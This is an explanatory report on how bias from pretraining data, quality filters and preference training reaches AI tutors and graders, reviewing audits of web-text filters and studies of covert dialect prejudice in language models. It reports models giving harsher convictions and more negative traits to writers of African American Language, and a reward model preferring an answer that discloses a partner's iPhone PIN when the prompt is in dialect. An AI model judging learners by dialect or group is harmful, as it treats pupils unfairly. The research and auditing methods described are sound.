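# Bias from pretraining data in language models used for teaching, and how to detect it before learners use them

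## How a language model trained on web text becomes a tool for learners

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of web text, books and code. Companies then use the trained model to build tutors, essay graders and writing assistants. Some groups of learners hardly appear in the corpus, and others appear mostly as stereotypes. Bias transfer occurs when a tool inherits a bias from the pretrained model it is built on. As a result, a pupil may get a lower mark, a blander comment or an easier exercise than a classmate would get for the same work.

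Teachers in the United States use AI widely, though the growth has stopped. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 60% had used an AI tool for work in the 2024–25 school year. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported 59% for the latest year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reported steady use. Grading is a small part of this use. Of the 545 teachers in Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% had used AI for their work. Among those users, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all the teachers surveyed, while 40% had used it to make custom learning plans for students at different skill levels. Such a plan determines how hard a student's work is, so a wrong assumption about the student can matter as much in a plan as in a grade.

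Pupils' use of AI kept rising between May and December 2025, from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school, according to K-12 Dive's report on *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026). *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 40% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork write their own answer first and then ask for feedback. Only 21% of teachers polled by Ipsos said their school provides AI software for students, so much of this use presumably happens in general chatbots that no school has checked. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found that only 18% of teachers had received any formal guidance from administrators.

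### From web pages to a base model

A hypothetical company sells a writing tutor for grade 8, where pupils are 13 or 14. A pupil pastes in an essay, and the tutor comments on it, suggests a mark and answers questions. Another developer trained the underlying model, starting from a huge collection of web pages.

Most such collections overlap with Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that it is not a random sample of the internet. The crawler starts from a list of addresses dating back to 2008 and reaches mainly wikis, news sites and blogs, heavily skewed towards English. A small, active minority of users writes most of what is on the web, and people from wealthy, educated, Western populations are overrepresented in that minority. School essays by 13-year-olds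 are presumably rare in the archive. A quality filter, a program that decides which documents enter the pretraining corpus, then removes spam and abuse, and may also remove dialects and the writing of whole communities.

Next, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and is adjusted slightly according to how well it predicted the actual next word. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further.

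An example with invented numbers shows how a lopsided corpus skews a model's predictions. Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 sentences that begin "The essay by the pupil from Northgate was" and 50 that have the same opening with "Southgate" instead, and that the next word is always one of three.

| Next word | Northgate: sentences | Northgate: predicted | Southgate: sentences | Southgate: predicted |
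|---|---|---|---|---|
| insightful | 600 | 60% | 10 | 20% |
| clear | 300 | 30% | 15 | 30% |
| weak | 100 | 10% | 25 | 50% |

Suppose a pupil from Northgate and a pupil from Southgate hand in the same essay. Before the essay's content has any influence, "weak" is five times as likely for the Southgate pupil. Training reduces the model's average penalty, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. On Southgate sentences, the average penalty would be 1.61 for a model that applied the Northgate percentages to both places and 1.03 for a model with separate Southgate percentages, so training pushes the model towards separate percentages. The penalty is the same whether Southgate pupils really write weaker essays or journalists only go there to report on failing schools.

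Real models compress patterns across the whole corpus instead of keeping such a table, so they can connect words that never occur together if both occur near some third word. A surname common in Southgate could therefore pick up part of the association without ever appearing next to "weak".

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues that harmful bias is inevitable in models of this design. Resnik considers three statements that are statistically true in the United States: a nurse works in healthcare, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning, and the second is a harmless fact about the present day. The third is also statistically true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Pretraining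 cannot separate the three, because they all help to predict text. Resnik grants that a model can give less biased or even unbiased answers when someone prompts it directly. He also argues from how training works and does not measure the bias in any particular tool, so finding out how large the problem is in a grade 8 tutor requires testing.

### What later training can add, hide or reduce

A base model continues text, so if it is given an essay, it may well produce more essay. To make it answer instead, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case pairs of instructions and good responses. People write some of these pairs, but other models increasingly generate them. Ziems and colleagues give the example of Stanford's Alpaca, whose instruction data came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A bias in the older model can enter the new one this way, even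 if the new model's pretraining corpus was free of it.

Developers then use preference training, which rewards the answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Typically, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Annotators reject slurs and open contempt, so the model produces fewer of them.

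Training on human preferences can also add the annotators' tastes to the model. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26, according to Ziems and colleagues. Peking University used 28 internal annotators for one well-known safety dataset. There is little apparent reason to expect either group to know what feedback is useful to a 13-year-old. Some projects deliberately recruit more broadly.

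Preference training can also hide bias. Resnik stresses that the standard method penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because without the penalty it can drift into gibberish that the reward model still scores highly. Much of what the model learned in pretraining therefore remains. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, which lets them object to a rude comment on an essay. If the model writes two polite comments on the same essay for pupils from different places, one demanding and one undemanding, annotators never see them side by side because they answer different prompts.

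The tutoring company now has three ways to adapt the model:

- It can fine-tune on student essays with teachers' marks and comments. Essays from pupils who are scarce on the web can fill a gap, but old marks also carry the old markers' prejudices.
- It can write standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. "Comment only on the essay" leaves less room for assumptions about the pupil, while "adapt to the student's background" invites them.
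- It can add retrieval, meaning that the software looks up course material and inserts it into the prompt. A detailed marking guide ties comments to stated criteria. A set of sample essays all in one style may make other styles look wrong.

*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that customisation leaves some biases from earlier training in place and may introduce new risks. The paper bases this on an earlier account of where bias can enter, so it identifies possible biases but does not report how often they occur. Experiments are needed to show whether a given bias survives fine-tuning.

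Finally, a pupil types, and the prompt that reaches the model contains her essay, the company's instructions, whatever she says about herself, and perhaps a profile with her name and language status. Any of these can trigger an association from pretraining. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, notes that models link names, dialects and identity markers with particular traits and occupations. It also cites evidence that telling a model to act as a "teacher" can shift its tone and reasoning. A model that passed its developer's bias checks as a general assistant may therefore behave differently as a tutor.

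### Gaps in the data and harms in the classroom

A group can be poorly represented in the data in different ways, which need different remedies. There may be too little text about it. In the invented corpus, Southgate has 50 sentences and Northgate has 1,000. If a website with ten "weak" sentences about each place went offline, the predicted probability of "weak" would fall from 50% to 37.5% for Southgate, but only from 10% to 9.1% for Northgate. Predictions about scarce groups depend on a few documents, and more text would make them more stable.

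When a group appears often in the corpus but mostly in stereotyped accounts by outsiders, adding more text of the same kind does not help. A thousand more news stories about failing Southgate schools would only strengthen the model's skewed prediction. The corpus lacks text by and about these pupils that shows them as ordinary learners.

The group's dialect may also be treated as an error, even though its grammar is regular. Style guides and correction exercises present its forms as mistakes, and a filter or a marker may score them as noise. A model can then respond to a well-argued paragraph in the dialect as a poor attempt at the standard language. Adding more of the group's writing helps little if the same data labels it as wrong.

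These problems matter because of what they do to pupils. Ziems and colleagues sort the harms under headings that are common in research on fairness:

- Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. In a school these are marks, prizes and places. If the tutor's suggested marks decide who enters an advanced English class, and equal essays from Southgate get lower marks, Southgate pupils lose places.
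- Representational harm is a demeaning, stereotyped or missing portrayal of a group. A pupil asks for a sample story about a classmate who uses a wheelchair, and every version makes the classmate an object of pity.
- Quality-of-service harm means that the tool works less well for some users. The tutor misreads sentences in a dialect and gives those pupils vague comments, while others get precise ones.

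A student who gets vague comments in October may write a weaker essay in May and lose a place in the advanced class, even if every mark is fair.

### Telling bias from good teaching

Unequal treatment alone does not show that a tutor is biased, since a tutor that gave every pupil identical feedback would fail most of them. A good tutor explains semicolons to a pupil who misuses them, but not to one who uses them correctly. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) cites research that students learn best at a particular level of difficulty, so material that is too easy can hurt them as much as material that is too hard.

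The difference should follow evidence of need, not group membership alone. Errors in the essay and a pupil's request for simpler words are evidence of need, but a postcode is not. The tutor can use the essay to judge need, so it doesn't have to rely on group averages, as a teacher who knew nothing else about the pupil might. Even an average that is accurate for a group can be an unfair basis for judging one member of it, as with the woman in the dress.

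Some labels justify one change in a tutor's response but not another. "English language learner" suggests that a pupil may want help with vocabulary, so a tutor has a plausible reason to offer a short glossary. The label gives no information about whether the essay's argument is coherent. If the tutor stops criticising the argument once it receives the label, that change is based only on group membership.

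Resnik formalizes the same idea by measuring the distance between the model's distribution of outputs for the full input and its distribution after removing any information that ought not to count. (His printed formula takes the inverse of that distance, which would make bias shrink as the forbidden information mattered more. The plain distance fits his definition better.) People have to decide what ought not to count, and for a tutor that is a judgement about teaching.

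Information about who a learner is reaches a model through explicit and implicit cues. An explicit cue states it directly, as in "the student is an English language learner". An implicit cue suggests it indirectly, through a name, a dialect or a hobby. Pupils give implicit cues all the time, usually without meaning to. A developer can delete explicit labels from a prompt, but can hardly delete the dialect an essay is written in.

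To find out whether a cue matters, researchers use a paired test, in which they change only the cue about the learner and compare the outputs. For the imaginary tutor, a tester would submit one essay twice, once with "I go to school in Northgate" and once with "I go to school in Southgate", and repeat this over many essays. Models usually pick words partly at random, so the same essay can get different marks on different runs, and each version needs several runs. Implicit cues are harder to isolate. A first name can suggest class and age as well as ethnicity, and rewriting an essay in another dialect may slightly change its meaning. A test that swaps only names will also miss a tutor that gives lower marks to essays in dialect regardless of who wrote them.

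A single teacher can hardly replace a paired test. In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators and six providers of educational technology, too few to represent either group. The educators felt best equipped to deal with technical harms, including biased content, through their own teaching. That seems right for an offensive passage, but an undemanding comment on an essay looks reasonable until someone compares it with the comment another pupil would have received. A paired test can't measure the educators' larger worries, such as lost learning and lost autonomy for teachers, because it compares outputs without observing how pupils use them.

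Once a test finds a gap, we need to know whether it could be chance and whether it is big enough to matter. Effect size, a measure of how large a difference is, helps with the second question. A common version divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the marks, which is roughly how far a typical mark lies from the average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this standard deviation is 10 points out of 100, and that the gap within pairs has a standard deviation of 5 points.

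In a test on 10,000 pairs, the Southgate version scores 0.1 points lower on average. The standard error, which measures how much that average would typically vary between samples, is 5 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.05. The gap is twice the standard error, which just passes the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance, but its effect size is 0.01, too small for any pupil to notice. In another test, on nine pairs, the gap is 3 points and the standard error is 1.67. That gap is 1.8 times the standard error, short of the 2.3 times required with so few pairs. The effect size is 0.3, enough to push some pupils below a grade boundary if the gap is real, so it makes sense to run more pairs.

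Even a large and certain gap could come from the corpus, the annotators, the company's old marks or one careless line in its instructions. A researcher can narrow down the cause by running the same pairs on the base model and each later version to see where the gap appears, or by training two models on corpora that differ in one respect. Both methods need access that model developers seldom give, and Ziems and colleagues add that incomplete records of what went into a corpus make the cause even harder to diagnose. A school with only the finished tutor can establish that the tutor treats Southgate pupils worse, but usually not why.

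## Which pupils' writing the filters on web text keep

A quality filter is easier to audit than a finished tutor, because a researcher who has the filter can score any text with it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) did this with pupils' writing. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

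### How the GPT-3 filter scored school newspapers

The filter is a program (a logistic regression) trained to tell two sets of text apart, and it contains no rules about good writing. The first set held Wikipedia, books and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended, and the second held raw pages from Common Crawl. In the rebuilt version, each set had about 240 million words. The program gives each short word sequence a positive weight if it is typical of the first set and a negative weight if it is typical of the second. To score a new document, it adds up the weights to get a sum z and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), that the document belongs in the first set.

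In an example with invented weights, the sum starts at −0.5. An article with the phrases "according to" (+1.2) and "the president" (+0.8) reaches 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. An article with "my friends" (−0.6) and "last weekend" (−0.4) falls to −1.5 and scores 0.18. The sum does not depend on whether either article is true or well argued. As Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) note in *AboutMe*, OpenAI sampled pages for GPT-3's corpus according to their scores, so a low-scoring page was less likely to be included but could still get in.

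School articles scored lower than professional news, as expected, since news sites supplied much of the first pile. In a sample of 10,000 school opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Each figure is estimated with the other features held constant. A 13-year-old's short first-person piece about a family meal would score lower because of its topic, its length and its use of "I".

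Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with census and school data. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in urban counties and in areas with expensive homes and many college graduates. Each effect was modest. The average score was one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

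The effects add up, however. Take two invented public schools. One has 2,000 pupils and is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The other has 250 pupils and is in a county that is 80% rural, in an area where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Based on the study's coefficients, the rural school's average score would be about 13 points lower, which is a real disadvantage but much smaller than the gap between politics and food.

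The school and area data together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The main comparison did not control for topic, so part of the gap may arise because pupils at some schools write more about national politics. The data describe places, not individual authors, and leave out schools that could not run a newspaper website.

The filter's scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality:

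- News articles from factually unreliable outlets scored about as high as articles from reliable ones.
- In 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, the filter's scores barely rose with the human markers' scores (a correlation of 0.12). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group.
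- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

The TOEFL result matters most for teaching. It suggests that this kind of filter can't separate learners' good essays from their weak ones and selects mainly by subject.

Lucy and colleagues found the same on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to work out who ran each site. They then tested ten filters, some for quality and some for English, on another page from each site. Topic usually predicted a quality score better than the writer's location did. When the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter like GPT-3's removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower.

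The filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, partly because many company pages are short product lists, and a country's scores had no significant link with its GDP. These results don't fit the idea that filters favour power and money. However, the language checks put some regions at a disadvantage. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, in part because pages that mix languages look less English. A bilingual class blog could presumably fail the check for the same reason.

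### African American Language in the corpora

Neither audit looked at dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. They ran a classifier that estimates a document's variety of English from its words, and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely variety.

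In corpora meant for general training, the share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to about 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that a filter had rated as educational, had a far lower share of 0.0009%, or 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion. The share in FineWeb, the larger corpus those pages came from, was about 0.03%, more than 30 times as high.

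Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the texts that the classifier had flagged in C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts wrongly flagged were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The classifier may also miss some texts that do use the dialect, since it was trained on tweets and a long web page may use the dialect only in places.

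Much of the remaining text poorly represented how people speak and write. The annotators thought 51% of the texts with real dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.

Filters caused some of the scarcity. C4 exists in two versions, with and without a blocklist that deletes every page containing certain words, many of them sexual. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American Language. It also made sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much rarer relative to other features of the dialect. Comparing text before and after filtering is the most direct way to audit a filter,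 but it requires the developer to keep the unfiltered version.

The evidence on newer filters is weaker. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them gave African American Language lower scores than mainstream white English. The dialect texts were those the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. In the C4 sample, annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the low scores may have gone to lists of search terms, which the filters are meant to mark down. The dialect texts were also shorter on average, and length alone can lower a score. Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so using a formal reference text does not always lower the dialect's scores. A paired test of the two varieties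 would give better evidence.

Word-based filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four content filters had flagged. The list of sexual words used for C4 caught 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 61% for women compared with 47% for men. Because the sample included only flagged sentences, these rates do not show how much of all web text about each group the filters remove. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reread, but the researchers had picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

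### How a program scores "educational value"

FineWeb-Edu is a corpus of web pages filtered for educational value. To make the filter, its developers asked Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching up to about middle-school level (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Points are cumulative. A page earns its third point if it is coherent and suitable for educational use, and introduces key concepts from the school curriculum. The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", among other things.

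Running Llama 3 on the whole web would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small program to imitate its ratings. The program converts a page into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and a linear regression turns those numbers into a score. The developers rounded the scores and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 9%.

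The prompt's criterion is whether a page would be good for teaching children, not whether it shows how children write. A textbook page about rivers should pass easily, but a pupil's muddled account of a river trip probably would not, even though a writing tutor will see far more texts like the pupil's.

Style affects the score even when the facts stay the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact and add none. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages changed from rejected to accepted. Two other educational classifiers gave similar results. The score for a chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score, after the rewrite replaced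 "I" with "the user" and added a heading. The score for a post that invited readers to answer the writer's haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79.

This is close to a paired test in which only the style varies, though an automatic rewrite can also change the content slightly. It does not involve dialect or pupils' essays, but it shows that an informal personal voice can get a text filtered out even when the information is the same.

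The ratings that the small program imitates are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 of the pages using the same instructions, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a newer version of Llama 3. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### The case for filtering

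Raw web text is full of menus, advertisements, duplicated pages and gibberish, so a model trained on it learns less that is useful. Penedo and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their training text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 33% for the one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% against 46%. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also reports consistent gains from an educational filter in Romanian. A tutor's mistakes in science harm all its pupils, including those whose own writing the filter removed.

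Some of the removed text would also do harm if it were kept. In C4, the blocklist deleted many passages that the native speakers judged to be stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. Including pupils' writing doesn't always benefit them, either. Many of the pupils in the newspaper study were minors, and Gururangan and colleagues chose not to train any model on their articles, to protect their privacy.

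The argument is weaker than the benchmark gains suggest, because the benchmarks consist of exam questions in formal English. They test textbook knowledge, so a model could get worse at reading a 13-year-old's dialect without its score falling.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained models on more and less strictly filtered text. Stricter filtering generally improved results on a science test, but it often made the models worse at predicting the "high-quality" examples that the filter treats as good text. This casts doubt on the assumption, common among filter designers, that a filter works by finding text that resembles those examples.

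Their explanation starts from what the classifier computes. If p is how common a kind of document is among the good examples and q is how common it is on the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives it the score p/(p + q). With invented numbers, a kind of document with p = 4 and q = 4 scores 0.5, while one with p = 1 and q = 0.25 scores 0.8. The second kind is only a quarter as common among the good examples, but it scores higher because it is a sixteenth as common on the web. The filter therefore gives lower scores to text that resembles the bulk of the web, which usually removes noise. Pupils' informal writing resembles blogs and forum posts, so the filter may well remove it too.

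Developers can filter less strictly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text whose makers set a very low threshold on their quality classifier to remove only noisy web pages. This keeps more varieties of writing but probably lowers benchmark scores somewhat. That trade may be worth making for a writing tutor, but nobody can tell how much pupils would gain without measuring how the text that stricter filters remove would affect the finished tool.

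### From the corpus to the pupil

No published experiment appears to have trained one model with the excluded text and one without it, turned both into tutors or graders, and compared how they treat different learners. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of filtering for German, did not evaluate its models for demographic bias and calls for audits of how filtering affects it. In 2026 the review by Ziems and colleagues still relied on the newspaper study and *AboutMe* for its account of whom filters exclude, and neither of those two studies trained a language model on the filtered text to see the effect.

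The nearest result is in an appendix by Penedo and colleagues, who measured how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predict various kinds of text, including tweets sorted by whether their language is closer to that of African American or white users. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction penalty per token, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Tweets | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Rise in average penalty |
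|---|---|---|---|
| African American language | 246.9 | 575.1 | 0.85 |
| White language | 98.5 | 192.4 | 0.67 |

The educational filter made both African American and white tweets harder to predict, with a somewhat larger effect on the African American tweets. Their perplexity was 2.5 times that of the white tweets before the filter and 3 times after it, so most of the gap already existed in FineWeb. Since the models differed only in their training data, this is evidence that the filter widened the gap, but it covers only the prediction of tweets. A model that predicts a dialect badly might misread a pupil's sentence, or it might understand the sentence and still mark it down.

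Two other results are suggestive. *FineVision* (2025) cites work by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English captions raised the scores of models trained on captioned images on Western-centred tests, but made the models worse for under-represented socioeconomic groups. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes an attempt to add dialect late, by translating preference-training data into African American English. The models' hidden biases about speakers of the dialect hardly changed. The dialect may have to be present from the start of pretraining, or one short round of translated data may have been too little.

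A university laboratory could run the missing experiment, because Penedo and colleagues have published both corpora and the models they trained on them. A researcher could fine-tune a matching pair of these models on the same marked essays and give both the same paired tests. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ in topic as well as dialect and style, so a cleaner experiment would add only one group's writing back to the filtered corpus, on topics it already covers. The published models have 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so even if the small pair treated all pupils alike, a larger pair might not.

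## How models judge learners who write in a dialect

A model can process a dialect well and still link it with unflattering traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models for such links without mentioning race. Their method, matched guise probing, used tweets in African American Language and in mainstream American English. Most later work on dialect bias builds on this method.

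### Matched guise probing

Linguists have used the matched guise technique on people since 1960. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents or dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listener with a language model. They put a tweet written in African American Language into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each adjective on a list. Then they did the same with a standard English version of the tweet. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The "be" is grammatical in African American Language, where it marks something that happens regularly.

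For n pairs of tweets, the score of an adjective x is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x after the dialect tweet) / P(x after the mainstream tweet) ]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. Here is an example for "lazy", with three pairs and invented numbers:

| Pair | After dialect | After mainstream | Ratio | Natural log |
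|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.25% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.125% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average is 0.22. Since e^0.22 is about 1.24, "lazy" is typically 24% more likely after the dialect version. The ratio cancels out how common a word is in general, so scores for common and rare adjectives are comparable. But it doesn't show how unlikely the word was to begin with. In this example the model would pick "lazy" less than 1% of the time in either variety, so it would rarely call people lazy even though the dialect makes the word more likely.

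Hofmann and colleagues ran the test on 2,019 dialect tweets paired with mainstream translations, and again on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. Comparing tweets with their translations isolates the effect of dialect, while the unrelated tweets are more realistic because people who write differently often write about different things. Both sets gave similar results. The models tested were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old now.

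### Character, jobs and court cases

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words they thought best described an ethnic group. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all linked the dialect most strongly with the same five words: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Based on people's ratings of how favourable each word is, the models' choices were more negative than participants' choices for African Americans in 1933, which were the most negative in the series. All the models also rated speakers of the dialect as having a lower IQ, which is the result closest to a teacher's judgement of ability.

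For 84 occupations, the average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less likely after a tweet in the dialect. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. Jobs with stronger links to the dialect had lower prestige on average, but the strength of the link explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

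In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in mainstream English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect writers and 22.8% of mainstream English writers. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the models had no proper basis for a verdict. Dialect might matter less when a model has relevant evidence, as when a tutoring model has a learner's whole essay, but this experiment didn't test that.

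### What a test that names race would miss

The researchers also ran a version of the test that described people as Black or white instead of quoting their tweets. GPT-4's strongest adjectives for Black people were then "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A developer who checked GPT-4 only by naming race would have found that its strongest adjectives for Black people were all positive.

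Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gap to what developers look for. Filters and annotators catch much of the open racism, but common preference datasets include no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two varieties alike. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, lists the strongest adjectives for GPT-3, which had no preference training, and for its successor GPT-3.5, which did:

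| Cue | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Dialect used | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

Preference training made the stated views much more favourable and left the hidden ones about the same. The strength of the 1933 stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119 when the prompt named race. When the prompt used dialect instead, it went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that could easily be chance. So the gap widened because the stated views improved. This compares only two models, and OpenAI has not published everything that changed between them.

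Larger models predicted text in African American Language better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named race, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. This suggests that difficulty processing the dialect was not the only cause of the bias. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text full of random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

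GPT-2 and GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so their bias must have arisen in pretraining. It is less clear which text caused it. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that parody the dialect, and these pages may have more influence because the dialect is scarce in the corpora. Nobody in this line of work has tested this by training models with and without the parodies.

Not every model shows the contrast between stated and hidden views. The adjectives GPT-2 associated most strongly with Black people included "dirty" and "suspicious", and all the models in *Aligning to What?* were unfavourable even when the prompt named race. The contrast also extends beyond dialect. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes a model that refuses when a prompt contains the label "Muslim" but gives a stereotyped answer about someone who "prays five times a day".

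### Bias in reward models

Preference training could in principle correct a bias against dialect, but the reward models that guide it have biases of their own. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher. When a rule-based program converted the prompts and answers into African American Language, this accuracy fell in every model, by 4 percentage points on average. In 12 of the 17, the drop was larger than chance would explain.

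Some of the mistakes were serious. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly preferred the answer that refused when the prompt was in mainstream English, but it preferred the answer that gave a PIN in the dialect version, which lacked the word "is".

All 17 reward models also scored mainstream answers above dialect answers when the prompt was in dialect, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. A tutor trained with these models would learn to reply in mainstream English to pupils who write in dialect. Some pupils may prefer this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

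The evidence that reward models mark down the dialect itself is mixed. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher on the converted texts. On 2,365 pairs that started from people's own dialect writing, nine scored the dialect higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. Speakers had rated the program's conversions as only moderately natural, so some of the penalty may have been for awkward writing. The texts people wrote themselves were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models are not built to score, so neither test is decisive.

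These results show that a language model could learn a new bias from a reward model after pretraining. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so the reward model's bias may also come from a pretraining corpus. Mire and colleagues think the bias arises partly because the dialect is scarce in preference data. They did not train a language model with any of the 17 reward models, so how much of the bias would carry over is unknown.

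### Newer models and other dialects

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Mainstream tweets got better ratings on nearly all of them, though most effects were small to moderate. The gap was among the largest for "articulation", with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69, and it was negligible for "determination". (These effect sizes divide the average gap by the spread of the gaps within pairs, so they are not comparable with ones based on the spread of marks.)

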